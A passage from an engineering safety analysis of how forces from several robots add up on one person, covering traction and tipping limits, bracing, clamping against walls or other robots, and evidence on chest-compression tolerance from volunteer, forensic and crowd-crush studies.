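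The extended formula fails when robots push from opposite sides. Because F is the size of a vector sum, two opposite pushes of 100 N give F = 0 and a perfect margin of 1, even though the person is squeezed between them. Pagliarani and colleagues say that clamping requires additional criteria. A group limit would therefore need one cap on the net force and another on the squeeze force, in addition to the caps at each contact. It would also need a way to measure the total when no single robot can sense all the contacts.

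Researchers have built a safety measure for a whole team of robots, although it uses distance and speed instead of force. Lippi and Marino (2021), in *Safety in human-multi robot collaborative scenarios*, wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet studied people interacting with tightly cooperating robots. They gave each robot a safety score that rises with its distance from the person and falls when it moves toward them, then added up the scores. If the total drops to a set minimum, the whole team slows down along its planned path. If that is not enough, the team leaves the path.

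With a simple sum, a robot far away could make up for one that is dangerously close. Lippi and Marino deal with this by setting the minimum high enough to keep every robot at least a chosen distance from the person. They tested the method only in simulation, with three mobile arms carrying loads between conveyor belts. They also note that loosely connected robots can each avoid the person independently once they abandon the task. Robots gripping the same rigid object can't do this, because they have to keep their positions relative to one another.

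An assessor can limit the combined force of an installation in advance, without measuring anything while the robots work. For example, allowing at most two robots within reach of a person and capping each at 70 N would keep their joint push on the chest within 140 N. The assessor can also look for places where two robots could trap someone, and for commands or servers that the robots share. But the assessor must know the layout and the number of robots. In a home, people may move furniture or add a robot, and there is usually no integrator to repeat the assessment. A cap on the total force can adapt to whichever robots are present, if they can exchange measurements.

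### Stopping every robot at once

Defenders of common control can reply that a channel able to carry a faulty command to every robot can also carry a stop command. Waymo placed interim restrictions on its cars on 20 April 2026, the day of the first flooding incident. Fox Business explains that it could do this immediately because it owns the whole fleet. But three household robots from different makers may have no common channel, in which case someone would have to stop each one separately.

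A shared stop could offset much of the added risk. If the shared fault occurs on one in 10,000 occasions and a stop works 99 times out of 100, the fault goes unstopped on one in a million occasions, which is as rare as three independent robots pressing together. However, this assumes that the stop fails independently of the original fault. If the server that failed was also meant to send the stop, the stop offers no protection.

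A remote stop may also come too late to limit an impact, since the force in the earlier collision example peaked after about 21 milliseconds. It is more useful for ending sustained pressing, though the result depends on what the robots do when they stop.

The outage in Wuhan caused no injuries, but it showed that stopping everything can be dangerous. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had halted in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that some passengers were stuck in their cars for nearly two hours. Robots that freeze while squeezing someone may keep squeezing, and letting go may drop a person they are lifting. A local fallback on each robot solves only part of this problem, because whether one robot can safely let go depends on what the others are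 doing.

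## How hard a mobile robot can push: traction, weight and bracing

The total of n × F assumes that every robot can press with the full force F its limit allows. An arm bolted to a factory floor usually can. A mobile robot can push steadily only as hard as its feet or wheels can push against the floor, which depends on its weight and posture. These physical limits hold even when the software fails, so they are an attractive safeguard for groups. However, they apply only when the robot isn't braced against a wall or another fixed object.

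### Slipping and toppling

When a robot pushes a person horizontally with a force F, the person's body pushes back on the robot just as hard. To stay in place, the robot needs an equal forward force from friction with the floor. Friction can supply at most μ times the force that presses the robot onto the floor, where μ is the coefficient of friction. On level ground, a robot of mass m therefore has a traction limit of

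F ≤ μmg

where g is 9.81 m/s². With μ = 0.5, a moderate grip, a 30 kg robot such as NEO can push with up to 147 N. A 66 kg robot, the average weight for a humanoid, can push with up to 324 N.

The force from the person also tends to tip the robot backward over its heels. If contact is at height h, the turning effect about the heels is Fh. The robot's weight resists with a turning effect of mgd, where d is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the edge of support, here the heels. This gives a tipping limit of

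F ≤ mgd/h

Suppose an upright humanoid has its centre of mass 10 cm in front of its heels (d) and pushes at a height of 1 m (h). It topples when the push exceeds a tenth of its weight, which is 29 N for the 30 kg robot and 65 N for the 66 kg robot. A robot topples before it slips whenever d/h is less than the friction coefficient μ, which for this humanoid means any push more than 20 cm above the floor. A wheeled base with 25 cm between its centre of mass and its rear wheels can push at the same 1 m height with a quarter of its weight, or 74 N and 162 N for the same two masses.

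The traction formula assumes a horizontal push. If the robot also pushes upward, its feet press harder on the floor and grip better. When it pushes upward at 45 degrees, the horizontal part of the force can reach F = μ(mg + F), which gives F = mg for μ = 0.5. This is twice the limit for a horizontal push, provided the robot keeps its balance. A robot helping somebody out of a chair pushes in roughly this direction.

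Neither limit applies to impacts, where the force comes from the robot's momentum. The 280 N impact of a rigid 30 kg body in the earlier collision example is almost twice that robot's traction limit.

### Leaning into the push

*Kinodynamics-based Pose Optimization for Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2023) explains that people pushing something heavy lean forward, lower their centre of mass and place their feet further back, and it plans similar postures for humanoids. Leaning raises the tipping limit because it increases d, which is how far the centre of mass is in front of the point where the floor supports the feet. To push with half its weight at a height of 1 m, a robot needs d to be 0.5 m.

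Experiments on the G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, show how much difference this makes. In *Thor*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a controller in simulation and rewarded it for shifting the robot's centre of mass to balance the load on its hands. They had a real G1, 1.32 m tall and weighing 35 kg, pull on a horizontal rope at hand height. For each condition, they ran 20 trials and recorded the highest force during ten seconds of steady pulling.

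With both hands, the robot reached an average peak of 167.7 N (49% of its weight) while walking backward and 145.5 N while walking forward, which loads the feet much as pushing does. Standing in place, it reached only 35 to 65 N when it pulled straight forward or backward. The lower figure is a tenth of the robot's weight, the same fraction as in the upright example above.

When the researchers trained the controller without the reward for leaning, the robot's peak force while walking backward was 104.6 N. Adding the reward raised this peak by 60% with the same motors and feet. A software update can therefore make a robot push much harder, and an assessor who has tested only an upright robot may underestimate its strength.

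In *PushMimic*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a G1 push a large box. In simulation, their controller still delivered the box accurately in half of the trials when the required push was 92 N. With a controller that hardly adjusted its posture, success fell to half at 66 N. They also had a real G1 push a box up a treadmill tilted at 10 degrees. As they added weights to raise the box's mass from 10 to 19 kg, the robot tilted its torso further forward, from about 47 to 53 degrees. If the real box had the same friction as the simulated one, the push rose from about 65 N to 124 N. The robot never fell in nine runs lasting 8.5 minutes altogether.

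A 35 kg robot can thus sustain a push not far below the 140 N limit for the chest. Zhuang and colleagues found that the extra push came from the leaning torso, not the arms. This matters for robots that detect contact through joint torque, because a force along a nearly straight arm produces little torque at the elbow or shoulder.

A leaning robot also depends on whatever it is pushing for support. In simulations by Li, Shi and colleagues, heavy loads caused the robot's centre of mass to move beyond the area covered by its feet. If a robot leans on a person like this and the person steps aside, the robot must take a quick step or fall towards where the person was standing.

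### Holding its ground

A robot that can step is also harder to push over than the tipping formula suggests. In *HULK*, Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a G1 that carries heavy loads. In simulation, they pushed the standing robot's torso for one second from behind, the front and the side, with six forces between 50 and 130 N. Their best controller kept the robot on its feet at 130 N in every direction. The controller from *Thor* did so up to 80 N, and the weakest of the five controllers did so up to 50 N.

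The 130 N result has two limitations. It was the strongest push in the test, so the robot might withstand more. It also comes from a teacher controller used during training, while the real robot ran a student controller trained to imitate that teacher and a second one.

A force of 130 N is 38% of the weight of a 35 kg robot, far more than the robot could resist while standing upright with its feet still. To balance a steady push of force F at height z, a robot of mass m has to place a foot further out by zF/mg, where g is gravitational acceleration. For a 130 N push at a height of 0.8 m, this distance is about 30 cm. If several pushes act at once, their contributions to the distance add up.

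These tests measured the force a robot can withstand, not the force it can deliver, but they indicate how hard it may be to shove a robot out of the way. A 75 kg person who stands upright and pushes at a height of 1 m, with their centre of mass 10 cm in front of their heels, starts to tip backward at about 74 N. To move a robot that can withstand 130 N, the person would have to lean into it. A robot that is this hard to move can also act as a support when another robot pushes somebody against it, although the person gains some room if the supporting robot steps back.

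### Several robots against one person's footing

A free-standing robot's steady push cannot exceed the lowest of its force cap, its traction limit and its tipping limit. Each robot stands on its own feet, so traction and tipping limits add up across a group, as force caps do. The table shows the largest push that robots without force caps could deliver in one direction. It assumes that an upright robot can push with a force equal to a tenth of its weight, and a leaning robot with half its weight.

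| Robots | 30 kg each, upright (N) | 66 kg each, upright (N) | 30 kg each, leaning (N) | 66 kg each, leaning (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 65 | 147 | 324 |
| 2 | 59 | 129 | 294 | 647 |
| 3 | 88 | 194 | 441 | 971 |
| 5 | 147 | 324 | 736 | 1,619 |

Multiplying the number of robots by the force cap (n × F) considerably overestimates the danger from light robots that stay upright. Five 30 kg robots, each capped at 100 N, could in theory press with 500 N, but upright they would topple at a total of 147 N. If they lean, each can reach its cap and the total is 500 N.

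The person has a traction limit too. At μ = 0.5, a 75 kg person who leans into the push can resist about 370 N before their feet slide. One leaning 66 kg robot pushes with just less than that, but two of them, or three leaning 30 kg robots, push with more. When everyone has the same grip on the floor, the heavier side can push harder. In socks on a smooth floor, with μ perhaps 0.25, the person can resist only about 184 N, which two leaning 30 kg robots can exceed.

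Most people would step back long before their feet slid. If there is a wall behind them, their footing no longer limits how hard the robots can press.

### Ways around the traction limit

Bracing means pushing off a fixed object. A robot with its back or heel against a wall gets the horizontal force it needs from the wall, so friction and balance no longer limit its push. Only the strength of its motors and frame does, along with its force cap if the cap works. NEO can lift at most 70 kg, which takes an upward force of about 690 N. If it could push that hard horizontally with its back to a wall, the push would be nearly five times its traction limit.

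Bracing against furniture helps less because furniture can slide too. A 60 kg sofa on a floor with μ = 0.5 can add as much as 294 N, twice what a 30 kg robot gets from its own feet. Hallways and narrow kitchens have many surfaces to push against.

Engineers have begun to make humanoids brace on purpose to avoid falling. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Bracing for Impact*, developed a controller that puts a humanoid's arms against a nearby wall when something pushes it. In simulation, the walking robot recovered from pushes of up to 100 N lasting 0.2 seconds. Bracing makes a robot less likely to fall on someone, but a robot that uses walls for balance may also have a wall to push against when it touches a person.

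Gripping a door frame or a heavy fixture has a similar effect, because the robot can pull itself towards the person with its other hand. Cables can multiply the force further. *Little Robots to move Big Things*, from the University of Pennsylvania's ModLab, describes small robots with winches that pull against fixed objects and use positions that give a very large mechanical advantage. For example, if a cable runs almost straight from a wall to a load, a sideways pull of 50 N at its middle creates a tension of about 290 N when each half is angled 5 degrees from the straight line. The benefit depends heavily on the cable material, since a stretchy cable bends further and loses the advantage.

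Another robot can take the place of the wall. Suppose two 30 kg robots stand in line and the rear one pushes on the back of the front one. The front robot can then press on a person with 294 N, its own 147 N of traction plus the 147 N from behind. If the rear robot pushes high enough, it also keeps the front one from toppling. The person feels only one contact, with twice the force the front robot could produce alone. A working force cap on the front robot's arm would register this force and make the arm yield, but if the robot's torso touches the person instead, the arm sensors may register nothing.

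With adhesive feet, a robot's traction no longer depends on its weight. In the mid-2010s, engineers at Stanford University built the µTug, a 12-gram robot. It can pull with 40 N, about 340 times its own weight, according to *MicroTugs* from the university's Biomimetics and Dexterous Manipulation Lab. Live Science's *Watch 6 Teensy Robots Pull a 2-Ton Car* gives a peak of 62 N.

Science News Explores' *Tiny microrobots team up and move full-size car* explains how the foot works. Silicone wedges a tenth of a millimetre long cover the sole, and normally only their tips touch the ground. A sideways pull flattens them, which greatly increases the contact area, and weak attraction between molecules then holds the foot to the ground. When the pull stops, the wedges spring back and the foot comes loose. To move a load, the robot rolls forward while letting out a cable, squats to anchor itself and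 reels in the load with a winch, then repeats the cycle.

Six µTugs moved an 1,800 kg car 12.5 cm in about a minute. This took less force than the car's weight suggests, because a car rolls easily on its wheels. Engadget's *Six tiny robots can pull a two-ton car* (2016) gives the team's force as 200 N, and the G1 in the *Thor* experiments towed a 1.7-tonne car with about 160 N. The µTugs' 200 N still exceeds the limit for slow pressing on the chest, though the six robots together weighed less than 100 grams. Low weight limits how hard a robot can push only if the robot relies on ordinary friction.

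### Body weight as a force

A robot lying on a person presses on them with its weight, even when its motors apply no force. This force is up to about 650 N for a 66 kg robot and up to 294 N for a 30 kg robot. The floor or a bed will often support part of the weight, but even half the weight of the 30 kg robot is slightly more than the 140 N limit for the chest. If a second robot falls on top of the first, its weight adds to the load.

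A force cap cannot reduce the weight of a robot that has fallen on someone. Cutting the power may cause such a fall, since many legged robots need their motors to stay upright. Someone pinned under a 66 kg robot has to lift or roll it off, or wait until it can get up by itself.

A robot that leans on an object transfers part of its weight to it in the same way. *Legged Robots for Object Manipulation* (2023), a review, lists this as an advantage for pushing because it makes the contact force larger and steadier. It is a hazard if the robot leans on a person. Suppose a 66 kg robot has its centre of mass 30 cm in front of its toes and its hands resting on somebody at a height of 1.2 m. Balancing the turning effects about its toes gives a push of 66 × 9.81 × 0.3 / 1.2, or about 162 N. The robot keeps pressing with this force if a protective stop locks its joints in that position, and it falls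 forward if the stop lets them go limp.

A fall is worse than a static load. When the centre of mass of a 66 kg robot drops by half a metre, it releases about 320 joules, roughly 200 times the 1.6 joules that the chest absorbed at the transient limit in the collision example. The floor and the robot's structure and padding absorb part of this energy, but the traction limit of 324 N still cannot be used to estimate how hard the robot can hit someone when it falls.

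### Pushing out of step

Robots produce their full combined force only if they push at the same time and in the same direction. The Stanford team tested timing by comparing µTugs with two kinds of small toy robot, one with six legs and one that moves by vibrating on bristles. They added robots to each group one at a time and measured the pull. According to Science News Explores, six µTugs pulled six times as hard as one. The six-legged robots worked well together when they walked but poorly when they ran.

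The vibrating robots did worst. David Christensen, who led the work, told Live Science that 20 of them sometimes reached only twice the peak force of one, losing 90% of their potential. This could happen if each robot pulled for only a tenth of the time, at random moments, so that an average of two out of 20 were pulling at any instant. When the team slowed the robots so that their pulls were more likely to coincide, each one contributed almost its full force.

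Robots that keep pressing on a person don't need to be synchronised, because their forces overlap anyway.

### Pushing at an angle

If two robots each push with a force F at an angle θ to either side of the direction of travel, their combined forward push is 2F cos θ. With 100 N each, they push forward with 173 N at 30 degrees, 141 N at 45 degrees and 100 N at 60 degrees, which is 13%, 29% and 50% less than the 200 N they would produce by pushing straight ahead. The sideways parts of the two forces squeeze the object, with each robot contributing 87 N at 60 degrees.

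Nguyen, Pham and Ngo (2026), in *DNPush*, designed a controller for robots that push from different angles. Each robot measures its own contact force and the angle θ between its push and the desired direction of travel. It sets its force F in proportion to 1/sin θ, so robots that push more nearly in the right direction push harder. This keeps the sideways part of each push, F sin θ, constant, and the researchers choose the settings so that the sideways forces from the two sides cancel. In their two-robot simulation, the pushes start at about 32 and 21 degrees from the direction of travel. The rule gives forces of 2.8 N and 4.1 N, and about 90% of the total force acts forward.

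In five trials with real robots, two of them pushed a 0.9 kg object with an average error in direction of only 0.6 degrees. Each robot pushed with at most 4.5 N, but the way they coordinated matters for larger robots too. They exchanged no messages, and each reacted to the way the object turned. Robots can therefore combine their pushes even if an operator cuts the network connection between them.

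Designers sometimes accept much larger losses. *ConPoSe* (Steinkrüger, Nilavadi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to help choose where up to 15 simulated robots should push an object. It accepts an arrangement if the vector sum of the pushes is more than half of the robots' total force and points in roughly the right direction. *PushingBots* (Tang, Zhang and Guo, 2025) also plans where each robot should push and how hard, partly so that a group can move objects too heavy for one robot.

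Even when the angles are right, small differences between robots can spoil a joint push. In *Cooperative Transport of Unknown Objects by Distributed Effort Regulation in Multi-agent Systems* (Mina, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), two small wheeled robots pushed a 3.5 kg box towards a goal. When both pushed with constant effort, two of three trials failed because uneven friction and differences in when the robots made contact sent the box off course. When each robot instead adjusted its effort according to how far the pushing robots were off course, all three trials succeeded, and the box's path was at most 7% longer than the shortest possible path. By default, each robot in this method uses half its pushing capacity and keeps the rest for corrections, so a well-controlled team often pushes with much less than its maximum force.

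Robots can still push hard when they fail to transport an object. Two robots that send a box off course are still pressing on it, and a person between them would feel each push.

Adding robots stops helping when they run out of room. In simulations by Mina and colleagues, a 10 kg object reached its goal sooner as the team grew from one robot to ten. Teams of 15 and 20 took longer than the team of ten because the robots kept moving to stay a safe distance apart. With an object three times the size, the team of 20 was the fastest.

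## When several pushes add up on one body

Suppose two robots press on the chest of a 75 kg person, each with 140 N, the limit for slow pressing there. The effect on the person depends on what else is touching the body. A free-body diagram makes this clear by showing the body alone, with an arrow for every outside force.

If the person stands in the open and we ignore friction at the feet, the two pushes are the only horizontal forces. They add up to 280 N, which accelerates the 75 kg person backward at 3.7 m/s². If the robots kept pushing for half a second, the person would travel almost half a metre and reach nearly 1.9 m/s, faster than most people walk. In practice the feet grip the floor, so the person steps back or topples.

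The front of the chest carries the full 280 N, but the load falls to zero at the surface of the back. Halfway between them, the force is 140 N because it only has to accelerate the rear half of the body's mass.

### A wall or a bed behind the person

If the person's back is against a wall, the body cannot accelerate, so the wall pushes forward with 280 N to balance the robots. The net force is now zero, but a squeeze force of 280 N passes through every cross-section of the body from front to back for as long as the robots press. The wall's force exceeds the 210 N limit for the back by a third, although both robots are within their own limits.

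The feet can change this figure. A person who braces one foot against the base of the wall and leans forward takes some of the push through that foot. If the foot takes 100 N, the force on the back falls to 180 N. But if the person slumps against the wall with both feet well out in front, friction at the feet pushes the body towards the wall and the force on the back rises above 280 N. The front of the chest carries 280 N in both postures.

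The table lists the force the wall exerts in several arrangements, assuming that every robot pushes at the limit for the region it touches and that the feet provide none of the resisting force.

| Robots pressing | Region against the wall | Force from the wall (N) | Limit for that region (N) | Force ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One on the chest | Back | 140 | 210 | 0.7 |
| One on the chest, one on the abdomen | Back | 250 | 210 | 1.2 |
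| Two on the chest | Back | 280 | 210 | 1.3 |
| Three on the chest | Back | 420 | 210 | 2.0 |
| One on the back | Chest | 210 | 140 | 1.5 |
| Two on the back | Chest | 420 | 140 | 3.0 |

Even one robot pressing with a permitted force can exceed the limit for another part of the body. If it presses on somebody's back with the permitted 210 N while their chest is against a wall, the wall presses on their chest with 210 N, 1.5 times the chest limit. An assessor can prevent this by applying the lower of the two limits. With two robots, this works only if the lower limit applies to their combined force.

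A person lying down cannot step away from a downward push, and the bed or floor is always beneath them. If two robots each press down on the chest with 140 N, the full 280 N passes through the chest. The bed has to hold up this force plus the person's weight, about 1,016 N in total for a 75 kg person, though most of the weight does not pass through the chest.

### Does the wall's wide contact make it harmless?

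A defender of per-robot limits can object that the wall spreads the force over the whole upper back. If the contact area is 400 cm², a force of 280 N gives an average pressure of 0.7 N/cm². Behrens and Elkmann list pressure thresholds of 160 N/cm² at the shoulder joint and 210 N/cm² at the lower spine, both from the Mainz experiment. Even if only 20 cm² around the shoulder blades touched the wall, the pressure would be 14 N/cm², less than a tenth of either threshold.

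This objection is right about the skin of the back, and exceeding 210 N at the wall probably wouldn't hurt. But spreading a force over a larger area does not reduce it, so the ribs between the robots and the wall still carry 280 N.

Zanella and colleagues' rule for robot parts, that the permitted force grows with the contact area, fails for a wall. They say the standard's force values are typically calculated for no more than 1 cm² of contact, so with 400 cm² of wall the rule would permit 84,000 N on the back, the weight of more than eight tonnes. The limit for a whole trunk therefore can't be based on pressure alone.

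Local pressure, total force on a body region, and compression of the whole chest therefore need separate treatment. The standards limit the first two, at least for one robot. They have no separate limit for whole-chest compression, which makes it harder for the ribs to move outward and let air in. Their chest limit keeps this compression low when one robot presses, but the experiments behind the limits did not measure breathing.

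### One contact or the sum

The published wording is unclear on whether a body region's limit applies to each contact or to the sum of all contacts. Zanella and colleagues describe the principle as finding the greatest load that a body region tolerates and then controlling the robot so that no interaction exceeds it. The first half suggests a limit on the region's total load, and the second a limit on each interaction. Behrens and Elkmann define load as the external "forces" acting on the body, and the plural suggests a sum. BGIA's older text limits the total external force on the collision area, which also favours the sum.

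The collision model also supports adding the forces together, because it represents a region's tissue as a single spring. If two robots compress the same spring, its compression depends on their combined force. Adding the forces is therefore the better reading, but nothing in these texts shows that the standard-setters had two robots in mind.

Even if each limit applies to the total force on a body region, it doesn't account for the force on other regions. If one robot presses on the chest with 140 N and another presses on the abdomen with 110 N, neither region's total exceeds its limit, but a person lying on their back has 250 N pressing on the parts of the body that move during breathing. A limit on whole-chest compression would have to apply to the combined force across regions.

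### Why duration matters

The force limits change once, at half a second, so the same limit applies to a contact of one second and a contact of five minutes. This makes sense for pain, which a person notices at once, but the effort of breathing against a load builds up. Raising the chest by 5 mm against 280 N would take an extra 1.4 joules per breath, and someone who breathes 15 times a minute would have to do this 75 times in five minutes.

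A person can avoid some of this work by breathing with the diaphragm, which pushes the belly out instead of the ribs. A second robot pressing on the abdomen would obstruct that too.

The load also depends on how a robot holds its position. A robot that regulates its force gives way when the chest rises, so the load stays at 140 N. If a protective stop locks its joints, the robot can't give way, and the force increases with every breath in.

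### Volunteers under weights

The closest experimental match to two robots at the chest limit comes from research on police arrests. In *Thoracic weighting of restrained subjects during exhaustion recovery causes loss of lung reserve volume*, Campbell, Dakin and colleagues (2021) placed sandbags on the upper backs of healthy men lying face down. Each load was 35% of the man's body weight, about 276 N on average. The researchers analysed data from 17 men, using electrodes around the chest to track the air in their lungs.

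In the first minute under the weight, the men moved about 13% less air than without it, and this did not improve over five minutes. They then pedalled hard on an exercise bicycle and lay under the weight for another five minutes, with their hands clasped behind their back, clasped behind their head, or with their arms at their sides. In the men with clasped hands, the amount of air left in the lungs after breathing out fell by 13 to 14% of a resting breath every minute. It stayed roughly level in the men with their arms at their sides.

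Campbell and colleagues interpret this fall as a sign that breathing was taking more effort. All the men stayed fully alert and found the procedure uncomfortable but tolerable. A load equal to two robots at their limit did not endanger healthy men for five minutes, but it measurably affected their breathing, and more so after exertion. The study tested only five or six men in each arm position. The researchers also suspect that a weight lower on the back, where the rib cage gives way more easily, would have had a greater effect.

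Even the force that one robot may apply is enough to affect the lungs. *Safety and applicability of a pre-stage public access ventilator for trained laypersons* describes tests in which researchers made volunteers' lungs harder to inflate by placing 14 kg of weights, a load of 137 N, on the chest. The volunteers were on a ventilator and each test lasted a minute, so the results don't show how they would have coped breathing on their own.

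The evidence conflicts at much higher loads. *Acute forces required for fatal compression asphyxia* (Kroll, Still and colleagues, 2017) treats 1,000 N as a safe static load. It relies on a 2007 experiment by Michalewicz and colleagues with people lying face down, which it describes as finding no broken ribs and no clinically significant effect on breathing. Campbell and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that people could move less air when breathing as hard as they could. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a healthy person has spare breathing capacity, but a robot may press on someone who has much less. Three of the 2017 paper's five authors had also served as experts in litigation over law enforcement, where a high safe load can help the defence.

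### From broken ribs to crowd crushes

Kroll and colleagues also estimated the force needed to break a rib cage. They modelled the ribs as rings joined by the breastbone and calculated the force that would break three neighbouring ribs on both sides, an injury that can prevent effective breathing. For an adult man, they estimated about 2,550 N of steady force or 4,050 N of brief force. About 18 robots pushing with 140 N each would reach the lower figure.

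They compared the model with records of "pressing", in which English courts had weights piled on prisoners who refused to plead. G. Keith Still, a crowd-safety researcher and co-author of the paper, has also collected estimates from crowd research on a web page, *Pressure modelling/analysis*. The table lists these figures alongside results from the experiments with weights.

| Force (N) | Equivalent in robots at 140 N | Who or what bore it | Outcome | Source |
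|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 1 | Volunteers on a ventilator, one minute per test | Lungs harder to inflate | *Safety and applicability of a pre-stage public access ventilator for trained laypersons* |
| 276 | 2 | Healthy men, 5 minutes | About 13% less air moved | Campbell and colleagues |
| 623 | 4–5 | Men pushed against a flat bar | Tolerable | *Pressure modelling/analysis* |
| 1,000 | 7 | Volunteers lying face down | No broken ribs | Kroll and colleagues |
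| 1,112 | 8 | A fatal case, 4–6 minutes | Estimated cause of death | *Pressure modelling/analysis* |
| 1,112 | 8 | The prisoner Nathaniel Hawes, 7 minutes | Survived with lasting chest pain | Kroll and colleagues |
| 1,680 | 12 | The prisoner Edward Burnworth, 63 minutes | Survived | Kroll and colleagues |
| 2,550 | 18 | Model of a man's rib cage | Six ribs break | Kroll and colleagues |
| 6,227 | 44 | A fatal case, 15 seconds | Estimated cause of death | *Pressure modelling/analysis* |

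A load of 1,112 N reportedly killed one person within six minutes, while another survived it for seven. Old court records are unreliable, and the fatal loads are estimates made after the event. People also differ in how much force they can withstand. Another prisoner, John Weekes, was reportedly close to death under about 1,560 N, less than Burnworth bore for an hour.

Chest compression can kill without breaking ribs, so the force that breaks ribs is a poor guide to the force that kills. Gill and Landi (2004) reviewed nine deaths in a crowd at a New York basketball game in 1991 and found no fractures. Voucharas, Vouchara and colleagues (2024), in *Accidental compression of the thoracic wall*, describe three men crushed by a truck trailer, an overturned vehicle and a stone slab. All three died with little or no injury to the bones and organs of the chest and abdomen. Fractures are still common,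 and Kroll and colleagues cite another series in which 11 of 14 people who died from chest compression had broken ribs. They state that their model does not apply to loads lasting more than about four minutes, when people die because they cannot breathe in enough air.

Crowds also provide direct evidence that pushes add up against a support. *The causes and prevention of crowd disasters* (Fruin, 1993) cites an Australian experiment in which three people leaning and pushing on a rail produced 1,370 N, and five people in a simulated panic produced 3,430 N. The total grew faster than the number of people because each person pushed harder, with the average rising from 457 N to 686 N. In an American experiment, three people pushing produced only 609 N. A force cap would prevent robots from pushing harder in this way, but their forces would still add up.

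Estimates of dangerous crowd forces range widely, partly because they measure different things. *Stampede or Crushing (Human)*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, gives forces of up to 4,500 N. Fruin infers forces above that level from bent steel railings, which may have carried the push of many people side by side. *Exploring the Consequences of Crowd Compression Through Physics-Based Simulation* (Sun and Badler, 2018) uses 4,450 N per metre of width, or about 1,335 N across a chest 30 cm wide. This is close to the threshold in *Mutual Information for the Detection of Crush*, which treats crowd forces above 1,500 N as potentially fatal, based on Fruin's collected studies.

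Direct measurements could narrow the range, but there are few. *A literature review of contacting force measurement methods for pedestrian crowds* (Zhao, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that experiments had mostly measured forces on the back, hands and other body parts, and had rarely focused on the chest.

Crowd researchers also distinguish net force from squeeze force. The simulation in *Modelling physical contacts to evaluate the individual risk in a dense crowd* (Wang, Shen and Weng, 2023) calculates the risk of crushing from the average load and its duration, counting only the front-to-back part of the load. In the simulation, people squeezed from the side near an exit had a low risk of crushing, though they could still lose their balance. For robots, this suggests that two pushes on the breastbone should have a stricter limit than the same two pushes on the shoulder from the side.

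Two or three robots pushing at their force limits are unlikely to break ribs or cause sudden suffocation in a healthy adult. The more plausible danger is a load of a few hundred newtons that nobody removes, especially if the person is already out of breath.

### Children and frail adults

Almost all these figures come from healthy men. Kroll and colleagues had no data to check their model for women, children or people with brittle bones, and they note that ribs lose about 22% of their strength between the ages of 20 and 50. As a rough indication of the risk, CPR chest compressions of about 644 N break ribs in 8 to 31% of patients, most of them older.

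Women tolerated significantly less force than men against the flat bar, according to *Pressure modelling/analysis*. UBC Wiki, a secondhand source, gives 162 N for young women and 242 N for middle-aged men as the force at which they can no longer resist compression. These values are far below the 623 N that men tolerated against the bar, probably because the tests differed. If the UBC Wiki values are right, the force from one robot at the chest limit is below both, but the combined force from two robots exceeds both.

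Body size matters too. The 276 N that affected men's breathing in the experiment by Campbell and colleagues was 35% of the men's average weight. For a frail adult who weighs 45 kg, one robot pressing at the adult limit of 140 N applies 32% of body weight, and two apply 63%. For a 20 kg child, one robot applies 71%, twice the share in the experiment, and two apply 143%. These percentages are only a rough comparison, because nobody has shown that tolerance rises in proportion to weight.

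Chest compression may kill very young children even when the force is not large. Voucharas and colleagues list infants swaddled too tightly among the accidental deaths it causes.

Pain is an unreliable warning for these groups. Behrens and Elkmann found that thresholds for pain and injury depended strongly on sex and moderately on characteristics such as age. In their pilot study of impacts on volunteers' arms, the thresholds for pain were also higher than those for injury, so a bruise or swelling could appear before the impact hurt. This preliminary result came from groups of 14, 4 and 3 people, and it conflicts with the later estimate that bruising takes three times the force that starts pain. Whichever is right, a limit based on pain assumes that a person can feel pain, show it and react. A baby, a sedated patient or someone with advanced dementia may not be able to do all three.

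One way to set a cautious limit is to scale the total force with body weight. A single robot pushing with 140 N applies a force equal to about 18% of an 80 kg man's weight. The same share for a 20 kg child is 35 N in total, or 17.5 N for each of two robots. That may be enough for a gentle hug, but not for lifting the child.

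## Clamping a person between two robots

When two robots press on a person from opposite sides with equal force, the squeeze force equals the force of one robot, not the sum of both. If each presses with 140 N, the squeeze force is 140 N, as it would be with one robot and a wall.

An imaginary cut through the trunk, halfway between front and back, shows why. The front robot pushes the front half of the trunk backward with 140 N. That half stays still only if the rear half pushes it forward with 140 N, so the force across the cut is 140 N. Likewise, when a person stands on a bathroom scale, their weight presses down on it and the floor presses up equally hard, but the scale shows the person's weight, not twice that.

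The two pushes may not be in line. If the front robot pushes at a height of 1.3 m and the rear robot at 1 m, the net force is still zero, but the two forces turn the trunk backward with a torque of 140 N × 0.3 m, or 42 newton-metres. A 75 kg person has to shift their weight by about 6 cm to stay upright.

Limits on each robot can still fail to protect a person if the robots were set up for someone who can move away, or if they respond badly after trapping someone.

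### A support that the risk assessment missed

ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), covers clamping by a second robot, at least in a factory. It defines quasi-static contact as contact in which a body part can be trapped between a moving part of the robot system and "another fixed or moving part of the robot cell". A second arm in the same cell fits this definition. The integrator must determine whether each contact would be transient or quasi-static. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 keeps this distinction.

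Practical guidance can define clamping more narrowly. Sirris, a Belgian technology centre, describes it as being trapped between the robot and something fixed. An assessor who follows this advice would look for walls, tables and fixtures, and might allow the transient limit in places where a mobile robot could later drive in. That robot may not be part of the cell. A home has no cell, and ISO limits the specification to industrial robots, though it adds that the principles can be useful elsewhere.

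Software that looks for clamps while a robot works can have the same limitation. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that calculates everywhere the robot and the person could be in the next few moments. It treats a possible contact as a clamp if the body part could touch a fixed object, the gap between the robot and the object is no wider than the body part, and the robot is moving towards the object. It makes a similar check for pairs of links on the same robot.

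The fixed objects are things like walls, the floor and tables, so a person leaning on a second robot in the open would count as free to move. The mathematics could probably cover this case, because it already treats the robot's own links as moving surfaces. The program would need the other robot's position and upcoming motion as inputs.

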